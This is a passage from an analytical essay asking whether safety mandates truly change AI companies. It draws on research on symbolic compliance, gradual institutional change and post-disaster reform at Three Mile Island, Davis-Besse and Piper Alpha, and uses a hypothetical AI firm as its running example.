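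Their result is still a reason to expect more from a mandate when the government has competent inspectors and courts. If Schnyder is right about legal style, it also matters who can sue. Shareholders who lose their votes know it and have a claim, but people whom an unsafe reactor or AI model might harm in ten years' time have not yet been injured, so a mandate to protect them depends more on the regulator.

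### How companies' own procedures become the legal standard

Litigation does not always pull practice towards the law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied employment discrimination in the United States, which has a strong tradition of litigation, and came to think that the courts were rewarding employers for their paperwork. She called the process legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern. It runs roughly as follows:

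1. Legislators pass a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers which offices or procedures to set up.
2. Employers create procedures that signal respect for the law. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced the spread of formal grievance procedures for non-union staff after the civil rights mandates of the 1960s. Large employers, those close to the public sector and those with specialised personnel departments were more exposed to the pressure.
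3. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend the same procedures to one employer after another, until having them looks like obeying the law. Managers also restate the law's purpose in their own terms. Preventing race discrimination, for example, becomes managing "diversity", which can extend to differences in how people dress.
4. Employers' lawyers present the procedures in court as evidence of fairness. Judges start to treat them as relevant, then infer fairness from the fact that they exist.
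5. Employers learn that a procedure can protect them whether or not it works, which leaves them little reason to improve it.

A procedure that an organisation adopts as a gesture can later become financially worthwhile. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) examines the case of grievance procedures. Once the courts had accepted these procedures as a sign of fairness, an employer that cared only about costs had good reason to adopt one.

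Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the later steps in *When organizations rule* by analysing a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for judicial deference, where a judge took a procedure as evidence against discrimination without asking whether it worked, or despite strong signs that it did not. Deference became more common over time. According to *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the district courts, where cases begin, in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it appeared in none of the sampled opinions before 1980 and in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

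In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's harassment policy required the plaintiff to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the person she accused, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both flaws but ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the sampled cases. The regressions imply that each procedure a judge accepted without scrutiny cut the odds of such a victory by about two-thirds. One such procedure would have lowered an employee's chance from 50% to about 25%. A procedure the judge had examined and found adequate would have lowered it to about 23%, so an unexamined procedure helped the employer almost as much.

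A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention a procedure only to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions cannot settle whether this happened, but they doubt it explains most of the pattern. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It was also just as strong in a type of ruling where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. Employers with formal procedures may instead have discriminated less and deserved to win more often, but Krieger and colleagues cite research that makes this unlikely as a general rule. Hiring and promotion targets brought more women and minorities into management when the government held employers to them, while common measures such as diversity training did little.

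These results are hard to reconcile with Schnyder's, because if the threat of a lawsuit prevents decoupling, the United States should have less of it than most countries. The results may differ because a court can count the classes of shares in a company's charter but cannot observe an employer's motive. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when they had to rule on something they could not observe, or when the employee had little power. Whether an AI company took enough care before releasing a model is more like motive than share classes, since a court or regulator would have to infer it from documents. The obvious standard would be the safety frameworks that AI companies wrote for themselves before any law required them.

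### When a symbolic structure gains force

The main objection to this view is that structures adopted only for show sometimes come to constrain an organisation, which must then follow its own policy or explain why it did not. Suppose Harrow hires a safety officer and adopts a testing policy only to satisfy a regulator. The officer may take the job seriously and refuse to sign off on a model that has not met the policy. An engineer fired for delaying a launch may quote the policy in court, and the regulator may ask why the minutes show no discussion of a failed test.

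For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett spent a long period observing an American elementary school. The school had officially accepted accountability, but its teachers ran their classrooms with little interference. A new principal then began to hold them to the official standards. Practice moved towards policy, a process Hallett called recoupling. In the turmoil that came with it, teachers lost routines they had relied on and turned against her.

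Hallett's case shows that recoupling happens, but it took someone with authority over the teachers to enforce standards that had already been available for some time. A safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss is in a weaker position than a principal, unless a court or regulator backs her.

Courts sometimes do hold a company to its own rules. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), another case that Krieger and colleagues describe, the company cited its rule against nepotism to explain why it had not promoted a woman married to a fellow employee. The court read the rule and found that promoting her would not have broken it, and that the company had often not applied it to men whose wives worked there. She won. Across the whole sample, employees did far better when a judge examined a procedure and found it inadequate. A formal policy protects a company only until someone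 with power examines it closely, and it can then become evidence against the company.

### What staff report about responsible AI work

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for the technology industry, reviewing 161 empirical studies. "Responsible AI" here covers work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Early studies described a few enthusiasts improvising this work, often with no connection to their companies' stated principles. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and internal oversight boards. Some companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. Staff also adapt fairness checklists to their projects, whereas earlier studies found that they rarely used them. These changes look like recoupling, in which an organisation's practice comes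 to match its formal commitments.

Other findings look more like Meyer and Rowan's buffer. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners worry that, without time and staff, their reviews will turn into box-ticking. A few studies looked at finance, healthcare and personnel work, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. They found that organisations often formally required fairness tests but rarely supplied the support or expertise to carry them out. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman and warn that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in the field.

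This is a warning based on what staff say, since 106 of the studies used interviews and very few observed people at work. Interviews can show that employees consider a review process hollow, but they are a poor guide to whether it ever stopped a product. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which probably helps them understand the setting but means they are not fully independent of the industry. They acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied generative AI, or developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

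The review also gives some support to the view that pressure from inside companies makes mandates more effective. Many of the studies found that companies wrote policies, created posts and allocated money because they anticipated regulation, even before anyone enforced it. Employees who wanted more safety work cited the coming rules to persuade their managers. A mandate can therefore strengthen the case for safety work inside a company, even where senior managers would have been content with a token response.

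### Whether more regulation can mean less control

In ordinary decoupling, an organisation adopts a new structure but its core work stays the same. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that the new structure can leave the organisation worse off. As regulation expands and AI systems become more complex, an organisation may gain committees, policies and reports while losing its ability to control the systems. Frimpong proposes four mechanisms by which this could happen.

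Authority fragments when legal, compliance, ethics, security and audit departments each get a share of the decision and nobody clearly owns it. Governance becomes symbolic when an organisation puts its effort into visible bodies that have no veto. Control also moves outside the organisation when it relies on AI models, cloud services and compliance tools from suppliers whose systems it cannot inspect, although it remains accountable for the results. Finally, the organisation becomes paralysed when people with overlapping duties and a fear of liability wait for one another to act.

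At Harrow, an engineer who noticed a dangerous fault on a Friday evening could once have withdrawn the model herself. After three rounds of regulation, she might need approval from the legal department, the compliance office and a committee that next meets on Tuesday. Even if all three were sincere and competent, the model would stay on sale all weekend.

Frimpong's paper is conceptual and does not test its propositions. He presents them as a guide for future research and does not claim that inversion happens everywhere. He is also not against regulation, but wants regulators to check whether someone has both concentrated authority to intervene and the technical access needed to use it.

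As it stands, the hypothesis would be hard to test. One proposition holds that inversion is more likely in organisations that have expanded formal governance without concentrating authority, but the paper's observable sign of inversion is largely that same combination. Reliance on suppliers could also grow for commercial reasons, even in a country with no AI law. Frimpong mainly has in mind banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies that buy AI systems. The companies that build the most capable models depend on outsiders for some of their computing, but they can inspect and withdraw their own models, so fragmentation and paralysis are the more relevant dangers for them. A fair test might measure how quickly companies withdrew faulty models before and after a mandate, and compare the change with that at similar companies the mandate didn't cover.

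### Telling a shield from inertia

Decoupling and inertia can look the same from outside. Telling them apart would require increasing scrutiny while leaving the company's contracts, skills and schedules unchanged. Suppose a regulator gains the right to see Harrow's test records before each launch. If Harrow's tests become longer at the next launch and shorter again after the inspectors leave, managers could have changed the old routine all along and had been protecting it. If Harrow pays fines, loses staff and still cannot complete the tests, inertia is the better explanation.

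An organisation's response to an easy change is especially good evidence of its motives. Harrow could easily send the committee its test results a week before a launch, instead of a week after, without breaking any contract. If it refused, inertia would probably not be the reason, and the refusal would suggest that the chief executive wanted to keep the committee out of the decision.

The test works less well for the unplanned decoupling that Crilly and colleagues describe, since managers who are muddling through may respond to inspectors no faster than managers held back by their routines. Means–ends decoupling is easier to recognise because the company has changed what its staff do each day, which an inertia theorist would not have expected, but accidents are as frequent as before.

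## The case that small additions add up to a different institution

A safety committee with no power in its first year may have considerable power by its twentieth. Political scientists who follow institutions over decades think this kind of gradual change is common, and that scholars overlook it because they expect either stability or sudden upheaval. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen made this case in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a collection of studies of rich economies. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), by James Mahoney and Thelen, explains which kind of gradual change to expect, and where.

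Rules distribute money and power, so people keep fighting over them after they take effect. Much of the fighting is over how rules are interpreted and enforced, because nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case, and other people usually have to enforce it. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, financed American Social Security from contributions to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Long after the populists had faded, the same provision protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it.

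The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 is closer to a safety mandate. As part of the compromise that got it passed, Congress more or less deliberately gave it a weak enforcement agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In Robert Lieberman's account, which Mahoney and Thelen summarise, officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Lauren Edelman and her colleagues studied the same law and found that judges increasingly accepted employers' procedures without asking whether they worked. Both accounts can be right, because the law's vagueness let its enforcers widen it but also gave employers a way to narrow it.

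### Four ways that rules change gradually

Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones or beside them. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary pensions alongside. Conservatives hope these will gradually draw support away from the public system. OpenAI's capped-profit subsidiary was also a layer. It left the nonprofit board's powers intact but gave staff a financial reason to resist their use. Layering can therefore weaken the purpose of the old rules as easily as strengthen it.

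Drift happens when a rule stays the same while circumstances change. As people in Japan moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party avoided reallocating parliamentary seats to match, which helped it stay in power. Lax enforcement can have a similar effect. The results of American workplace safety law have varied widely between presidents, depending on how vigorously the Occupational Safety and Health Administration applied it.

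Conversion means turning an existing rule or body to a new purpose. New leaders of the YMCA (Young Men's Christian Association), for example, slowly turned a mainly religious organisation into a broader community one. A French case is more worrying for regulators. In the early 1980s a Socialist government passed the Auroux laws, which gave workers more say in each plant and were meant to strengthen the country's weak trade unions. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-specific forms of representation that competed with the unions, and collective bargaining became weaker. An inspector would still have found plenty of worker representation in these companies, because the employers had used the mandate for their own ends.

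Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. It can happen quickly, as in a revolution, or take decades. In China and Cuba, market institutions developed in competition with the state-run economy, and people gradually switched to them.

### Which kind of change to expect

Mahoney and Thelen use two conditions to predict what kind of change will occur. The first is whether defenders of the existing rule can block changes to it, either because they are powerful or because a change needs approval at many stages. The second is how much room the rule leaves for interpretation or uneven enforcement.

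| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto power | Layering | Drift |
| Weak veto power | Displacement | Conversion |

When a rule is clear and its defenders are strong, reformers can neither repeal nor reinterpret it, but they may be able to add something beside it. When the rule is loose and its defenders are strong, its wording is safe, but it can still lose its effect because people who benefit from neglect can veto the updates needed to keep it effective. When the rule is clear and its defenders are weak, reformers have reason to replace it, since they cannot reinterpret it and nobody can stop them. When the rule is loose and its defenders are weak, reformers can start using it differently, which is easier than fighting to repeal it.

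Each combination also favours a certain kind of person. "Subversives" obey the rules while working to replace them, and they tend to add layers. Under Brazil's military government, activists who wanted a universal health service entered the existing system and built up local services alongside it. "Parasites" benefit from an institution while weakening it, which causes drift. Kenyan con men sold fake land documents to people who trusted real ones, and politicians adopted similar methods instead of stopping them. "Insurrectionaries" openly attack the old rules, while "opportunists" use the existing rules and convert them when that benefits them.

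### A safety committee under two kinds of ownership

Suppose that Harrow's founder is its chief executive and holds 60% of the votes. A new law requires Harrow to have a safety committee but does not specify who approves launches. Under Harrow's bylaws, the chief executive alone approves each launch. The founder can vote down any amendment to this rule, and its wording is too clear to reinterpret, so the table predicts layering.

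The committee would begin with no say over launches. A second law might entitle it to see test results beforehand, and a third might require the founder to publish reasons for overruling it. Harrow's insurer might later refuse to cover any launch the committee had opposed. The bylaw would be unchanged, but in practice the founder would need the committee's agreement, which is a fundamental change. But the founder can add layers too, such as a fast track for "minor updates" that the committee never sees.

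If the bylaws say only that Harrow launches models after "adequate testing", the table predicts drift. Two weeks of tests may have been adequate for a model that answered questions. The founder can keep calling two weeks adequate once the models work unsupervised for days, and can vote down any proposal to specify a longer period.

Now suppose that Harrow has thousands of shareholders, none with more than 3% of the votes. With the precise bylaw, a majority could give the committee the power to approve launches at a single annual meeting, which would be displacement. With the vague one, no amendment would be needed, because the committee could gain a veto by declaring that testing is adequate only when its members are satisfied. That would be conversion, which could also favour the chief executive, who might keep the committee busy drafting reports for regulators.

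Ownership is only a rough guide to veto power. Scattered shareholders find it hard to act together, so a chief executive with few shares may be nearly as secure as a founder with a majority. But a majority founder who comes to want safer launches can change the rule overnight, because the founder has the votes and no longer defends it.

Veto power also covers only some rules. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of an independent central bank that may be able to block changes to finance but not to welfare. Harrow's founder can block a bylaw but has no vote in the legislature. A statute that only requires a committee leaves the founder's veto over launch rules intact, but one that lets the committee refuse a launch bypasses it. The table might then predict displacement even at a company with a controlling founder, if the founder's lobbyists could not stop the bill.

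At most founder-controlled companies, the theory predicts that an ordinary mandate will add committees and documents while the founder keeps the final decision for years. Theories of path dependence and decoupling predict the same, so an observer would need to return several times to tell the three accounts apart. If layering is occurring, each addition should make the next one easier to obtain, and the committee should eventually win arguments it used to lose. If the duty is vague, its effects should also change when different people enforce it, even if nobody amends the text.

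### Evidence from corporate governance reform

The broadest evidence about companies concerns national rules on corporate governance. Scholars had long argued over whether these rules were converging on one worldwide model or whether each country kept its own, and the evidence was mixed. In *Corporate Governance Reforms and Firm Ownership Around the World*, Otten, Heugens and Schenk (2006) compared reforms in 22 wealthy countries and proposed a third description, "local repairs in light of global ideals". They could predict the direction of a country's reforms from its dominant pattern of share ownership if they assumed that every country wanted to become richer through broader and deeper capital markets.

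On this reasoning, a country where a few families own most large companies might demand more disclosure, so that outsiders are willing to invest. A country with scattered shareholders might instead tighten control over managers. Both would be pursuing the same ideal by fixing the part of their own system that stood in the way. Each country's history would then determine which reforms it made, but would not prevent reform.

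Heugens and Otten (2007), in *Beyond the Dichotomous Worlds Hypothesis*, examined the governance codes of 38 countries and reached a compatible conclusion. They identified five "logics", which are historical patterns of practices, beliefs and rules. Researchers had usually sorted countries into two models, an Anglo-American one that serves shareholders and a Eurasian one that serves a wider group of stakeholders.

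European evidence points more towards imitation. Gerner-Beuerle (2016), in *Diffusion of regulatory innovations*, tracked central provisions of the codes that most European countries have adopted for listed companies since the 1990s. The first codes were written for particular countries, yet best-practice standards became very similar across legal traditions. The spread of these standards had a statistically significant effect even after he controlled for legal tradition and ownership structure. He asks whether code writers respond to local conditions or mainly worry about falling behind international benchmarks. If they mainly worry about benchmarks, the codes serve less to fix local problems than to look respectable, like the structures Meyer and Rowan described.

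These findings conflict less than they seem to, because countries can adopt a common standard and still fit it to different systems. *Convergence and Persistence in Corporate Law and Governance*, a survey of 15 years of research and reform, calls this "divergence in convergence". Samanta (2019), in *Convergence to shareholder primacy corporate governance*, coded governance regulations in 21 countries from 1995 to 2014 and describes a marked shift towards shareholder primacy, strongest in developing countries. Some of these countries began with few or no governance rules. Path dependence theory would predict larger changes there, but a country that starts near zero on an index also has more room to rise.

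All of these studies concern laws and codes, so they show at most that national rules change by adaptation. They cannot show that the additions accumulated until someone new could stop a company from acting. Gerhard Schnyder's comparison of four countries, in the previous section, shows that company practice can follow the law only loosely.

Marie-Laure Djelic and Sigrid Quack's *Overcoming Path Dependency* (2007) looks more directly at how a long sequence of steps can transform a system. It compares two pairs of case studies. In one pair, a country's established practices collided with another country's. In the other, national institutions had to respond to rules that emerged across borders. Transformation often came from a succession of small steps and turning points, none of them decisive alone, which Djelic and Quack call path generation. They stress that national systems are open to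 continuing pressure from abroad, whereas theories of lock-in tend to treat a path as closed. AI companies are at least as exposed, since they sell the same models in many jurisdictions and each legislature can add its own requirements. But a handful of case studies can only show that small steps sometimes transform a system.

*Pathways of institutional change* (Micelotta, Lounsbury and Greenwood, 2017) gives a rough indication of how much research supports the idea. It reviews 119 empirical articles published in management journals between 1990 and 2015, about 70% of them qualitative, and sorts the changes they describe by pace (revolutionary or evolutionary) and scope (transformational or developmental). Transformational changes overturned or greatly altered what people in a field accepted and valued, while developmental ones only stretched existing arrangements.

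| Pathway | Pace | Scope | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Revolutionary | Transformational | 47 |
| Alignment | Evolutionary | Developmental | 46 |
| Accommodation | Revolutionary | Developmental | 15 |
| Accretion | Evolutionary | Transformational | 11 |

Only the 11 studies of accretion, about 9% of the total, describe slow steps that produced a transformation. In one of them, by Smets, Morris and Greenwood, people inside one organisation changed their practices as they struggled to get their daily work done, and the changes spread until they altered the whole field's assumptions. No crisis or determined reformer was involved. Four times as many studies describe slow steps that left the basic arrangement in place.

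The review's proportions are a poor guide to how often each kind of change happens. Micelotta and colleagues think researchers have assumed that dramatic causes have dramatic effects and small causes have small ones, and have chosen their cases accordingly. Accretion is also easy to miss, because people rarely resist or report improvisations they haven't noticed. The review is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only studies of institutions that changed. It leaves out the committees and procedures that piled up for decades without affecting anything, which would count most heavily against the layering argument.

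### Whether the theory can be wrong

A critic could say that scholars assign the four modes once they know the outcome. OpenAI's 2019 restructuring was layering if one looks at the new subsidiary, conversion if one thinks the nonprofit had come to serve a business, or the start of a slow displacement if one looks ahead to the public benefit corporation of 2025. The types of people are defined even more loosely. Subversives hide their aims and may look like supporters of the institution, so a researcher may not recognise them until they have succeeded. Opportunists may or may not want to preserve an institution, and may or may not follow its rules.

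The best reply is that researchers can check the two conditions in the table before a law takes effect. They can read a company's bylaws, count the votes and write down which mode to expect. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg's majority implies strong veto power as long as he defends the existing rules. The prediction would fail if Meta replaced a precise rule about launches against his wishes when no statute required it. The test would still depend on judging how vague a rule is, and researchers should make that judgement before they know the result.

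A second criticism is that the theory was developed for states. A government has legislators, judges and officials whom no single person can dismiss, so a reformer can survive inside it for years. Harrow's chief executive could dismiss a subversive engineer and dissolve her committee in a day. Public programmes also create their own defenders, such as pensioners who vote, whereas an internal safety team may disappear without anyone outside the company noticing.

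But several of the original examples concern organisations and employers, including the YMCA and the French firms. German trade unions opposed company-based apprenticeships when these began in the late nineteenth century, then came to defend them as more union members had trained that way. *Gradual institutional change* (2013), a post on the Understanding Society blog, also notes that Mahoney and Thelen's description of institutions fits well with Fligstein and McAdam's account of organisations as fields in which groups compete for position. The comparison with states seems sound when a statute protects the new layer, because the chief executive cannot simply remove it. It is much weaker for committees that a company creates voluntarily.

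### Whether gradual change is fast enough for AI

The documented cases took from a few years to several decades. Brazil's health reform took 24 years, from 1964 to 1988. German unions took decades to change their minds about apprenticeships. French employers turned the Auroux laws against the unions within about ten years. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), seven years after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, the US Supreme Court extended the act to hiring tests that looked neutral but excluded black applicants. A company that launches a model every quarter, as Harrow does, would release 28 models in seven years and 96 in 24. If one of the early models can cause a catastrophe, a committee that gains real power only in its second decade will be too late to prevent it.

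The slowest examples may exaggerate how long gradual change takes, since the pace depends partly on how often people can make changes. Brazil's activists had to build health services across a very large country, but a company can revise its test procedure after every launch. Reinterpretation can also be quick because it needs no new statute. A new president can, within months, change how an agency enforces workplace safety law. But the next president can change it back, and companies can reinterpret their duties just as quickly.

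A harder problem is that fast technology speeds up drift more than it speeds up legislation. Suppose a law requires Harrow to test each model for two weeks, which is enough to cover everything its first model can do. Legislators add a week every year, and Harrow always complies. But the range of things its models can do doubles every year, and so does the testing they need. The required tests cover 75% of what the models can do after one year and 50% after two. After five years the law requires seven weeks of tests, up from two, but full coverage would take 64 weeks, so the required tests cover about 11%.

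Better testing tools would slow this decline. Legislators could also avoid it by requiring tests of everything a model can do, however long that takes, instead of a set number of weeks of testing. They would then need a regulator who could tell whether Harrow had left anything out.

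## The case that a disaster followed by a strong mandate can remake an organisation

Gradual change often takes decades, but some organisations have changed course within a few years of a catastrophe. The best-known cases are American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and British offshore oil after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988. Scholars who study such cases mostly accept that organisations normally resist change, but they argue that a disaster weakens this resistance for a while, so a strong mandate can achieve what it could not have before.

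### Why a crisis loosens constraints

Political scientists call such a period a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Powerful people have more options because the economic, cultural and organisational pressures that normally limit them relax, and their choices then narrow the options available later. The period only has to be short compared with how long its effects last, so a decade could be a juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one that appears the following year.

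Most of the pressures that a disaster relaxes are ones that path dependence theorists describe. Suppose that one of Harrow's models causes a disaster. Harrow suspends its quarterly launches, so a long test programme no longer delays a launch. Customers are renegotiating their contracts anyway, and engineers who argued for speed have lost credibility. In the urn model, the late outsider had to add 170 black balls to cut red's share from 90% to a third. If a disaster first removes nine-tenths of the balls, leaving nine red and one black, the outsider has to add only 17. As the urn refills, the new share becomes as hard to shift as the old one was.

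A crisis need not open every part of an organisation to change. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that a juncture for one institution may leave others unaffected, even closely connected ones. After its disaster, Harrow might rewrite its test rules and leave its founder's voting shares untouched.

They also object to defining critical junctures by the change that follows. A period when people could have made a reform but considered and rejected it was still a critical juncture, and a scholar who leaves out these near misses will overestimate how often crises lead to reform. The five days after OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman were arguably such a period. Several very different outcomes were possible, including the company's collapse, but the nonprofit board ended up with the same written powers as before.

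### What firms did after a shock

*Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium* (Romanelli and Tushman, 1994) tested a similar idea on American minicomputer makers, tracking changes in their strategies, structures and distribution of power. A large majority of transformations happened rapidly, across most or all areas of a firm's activity. Major changes in a firm's environment and the arrival of a new chief executive influenced these transformations. Small changes did not accumulate into transformations, which is direct evidence, at least inside a firm, against the argument that small additions add up. But minicomputers were a young, turbulent industry, and the study did not concern safety mandates.

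Other researchers found more gradual change. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, objected that scholars had concentrated on rare upheavals although many firms change continuously. Wischnevsky and Damanpour (2005), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation*, repeated the minicomputer test on 50 American bank holding companies between 1975 and 1995 and found that sudden and gradual transformations were both common. Sudden ones were more likely after major shifts in regulation and after a new top executive arrived from outside. A severe fall in a bank's performance made transformation less likely, so a crisis does not always loosen constraints. Perhaps managers become cautious when their bank is losing money, while a change in the law forces every bank to act.

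Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001), in *Organizational Environments in Flux*, studied regulatory shocks more closely. They followed 119 nonprofit general hospitals in California from 1978 to 1991 and all 216 of the state's savings institutions, which mainly made home loans, from 1977 to 1986. In 1982 new laws exposed the hospitals to price competition and new rivals, and let the savings institutions invest much more widely. The researchers recorded which of 135 services each hospital offered and how each savings institution spread its money across markets, as well as financial returns and changes of chief executive.

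Hospitals responded by cutting services, but this tendency faded over about five years and then reversed. Savings institutions moved into new lines of business at once, then slowed down. Neither industry replaced its chief executives immediately, but the replacement rate rose by about 10% a year in hospitals and 24% a year in savings institutions. Hospitals that replaced their chief executive soon after the shock had a return on sales about 1.6 points higher, where the average was 3.9, but this advantage disappeared after about five years.

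Haveman and colleagues conclude that a regulatory shock loosens inertia and reduces the disadvantages of changing relative to staying put, whereas a theorist of structural inertia would have expected such upheaval to do harm. They contrast their results with a study of Finnish newspapers, in which transformations after censorship and other shocks made the papers more likely to close.

However, the California shocks were mainly deregulation, and none gave anyone new power to stop a dangerous activity. Rapid change can also make an industry less safe. Savings institutions that broadened their investments had better returns up to 1986, when the data end. Over the following decade, more than a thousand American savings institutions failed, many after risky lending outside the home loan market.

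### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted, though little radiation escaped. Nobody had passed on to Three Mile Island the lesson from an incident eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor of similar design. A valve of the same kind had stuck open there and the operators had also cut back the water, but they noticed the open valve in time.

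A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its *Commission Recommendations* covered control-room design and safety research, and placed responsibility for safe operation on the companies that held the licences. That same year, without waiting for Congress to act, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. No law required them to do so, so INPO is not itself an example of a mandate. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which enforces mandatory rules and can order a reactor to shut down.

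Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, an article from INPO's early days, reported that INPO had an annual budget of $11 million and planned to inspect every participating plant each year. INPO's teams include staff from other utilities, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. If a team finds a serious gap, it records the gap and its causes as an "area for improvement" and works with the plant to close it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also sends plants reports on events elsewhere, with recommendations. Such a report about Davis-Besse might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

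Chief executives of the inspected companies sit on INPO's board, which is an obvious weakness. INPO tries to compensate by making a poor inspection expensive and embarrassing. Slides by Ellis, its chief executive in 2010, list numerical grades, tough language, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates. The grades are confidential so that staff will speak frankly to inspectors, but insurers use the results when setting premiums. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority. If a plant does not improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or the replacement of executives.

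At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from INPO was not enough without the regulator. In December 1985 INPO concluded that the plant's performance was still declining, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both operating reactors to shut down because of misconduct by operators, some of whom had slept on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and the utility's chief executive retired early the next year.

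The industry's record improved greatly, though not all at once. Federal energy statistics show that American reactors produced about 64% of their maximum possible output in 1978, 56% in 1980, 57% in 1987, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in a part that INPO wrote, reports that half of the industry's reactors are now available to produce more than 93% of their possible output, and that radiation doses and workplace accidents are close to record lows. But it also reports that scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

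Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of these reforms, called the change in safety standards and management an extraordinary transformation and credited much of it to self-regulation. By the three-part measure of change, the change was, on balance, fundamental. The formal structure clearly changed, because the industry gained an inspectorate and a system for sharing lessons. Decision rights changed less on paper, since the government could already close reactors before 1979, but in practice a plant's managers could no longer decide by themselves whether it was good enough. Outsiders with technical knowledge could now report its faults to the company's board, the insurers and the other utilities. Peach Bottom and the fall in scrams suggest that decisions in the plants changed too.

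Critics doubted that the federal regulator, the NRC, had changed as much. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, takes its title from a 1987 remark by an NRC official who thought the agency had given in to industry pressure. It also quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that he knew of no other regulator so eager to obstruct its own work. If they were right, the NRC was unwilling to make full use of its powers, even in the years when the industry was improving fastest.

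### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

The most serious evidence against the nuclear industry's success comes from Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency systems to keep the core from melting.

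The acid had been leaking for years, and plant staff had seen deposits of boron and rust but had not cleaned the lid well enough to find the cause. Neither the NRC's inspectors nor INPO's visiting teams had caught the leak. By autumn 2001 the NRC knew that reactors of this type could crack in the place where the leak was later found, and its staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until refuelling in the spring, and the two sides settled on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had accepted the delay largely to limit FirstEnergy's costs.

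All the structures that the industry and government had built after 1979 were in place, and the regulator had the right to stop the reactor. But it gave way when a shutdown would have cost a company money and the fault was probable but unproven. The usual performance figures gave little warning, since a reactor can run at full output for years while acid corrodes its lid. Rising output and fewer scrams are therefore better evidence of careful daily operation than of protection against a rare catastrophe.

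Davis-Besse suggests that a transformation after a disaster can weaken as memories fade, even if nobody repeals the reforms. But it does not show that the industry had gone back to its old ways. The plant stayed shut for two years, FirstEnergy paid tens of millions of dollars in penalties, and the NRC required inspections of the same parts at other reactors. Before 1979 a fault of this kind might have attracted much less attention.

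### British offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an Occidental Petroleum platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas towards the fire because their managers were reluctant to stop production without approval from shore. The disaster killed 167 people. Some of them might have survived if those managers had been sure they could shut down on their own authority.

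The British government asked Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to lead a public inquiry. He reported in November 1990 and criticised both Occidental's management and the Department of Energy, whose inspector had visited the platform shortly before the fire and noticed little wrong. The department was responsible for both promoting oil production and regulating safety. Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. In April 1991 it moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, a separate regulator with no duty to promote oil.

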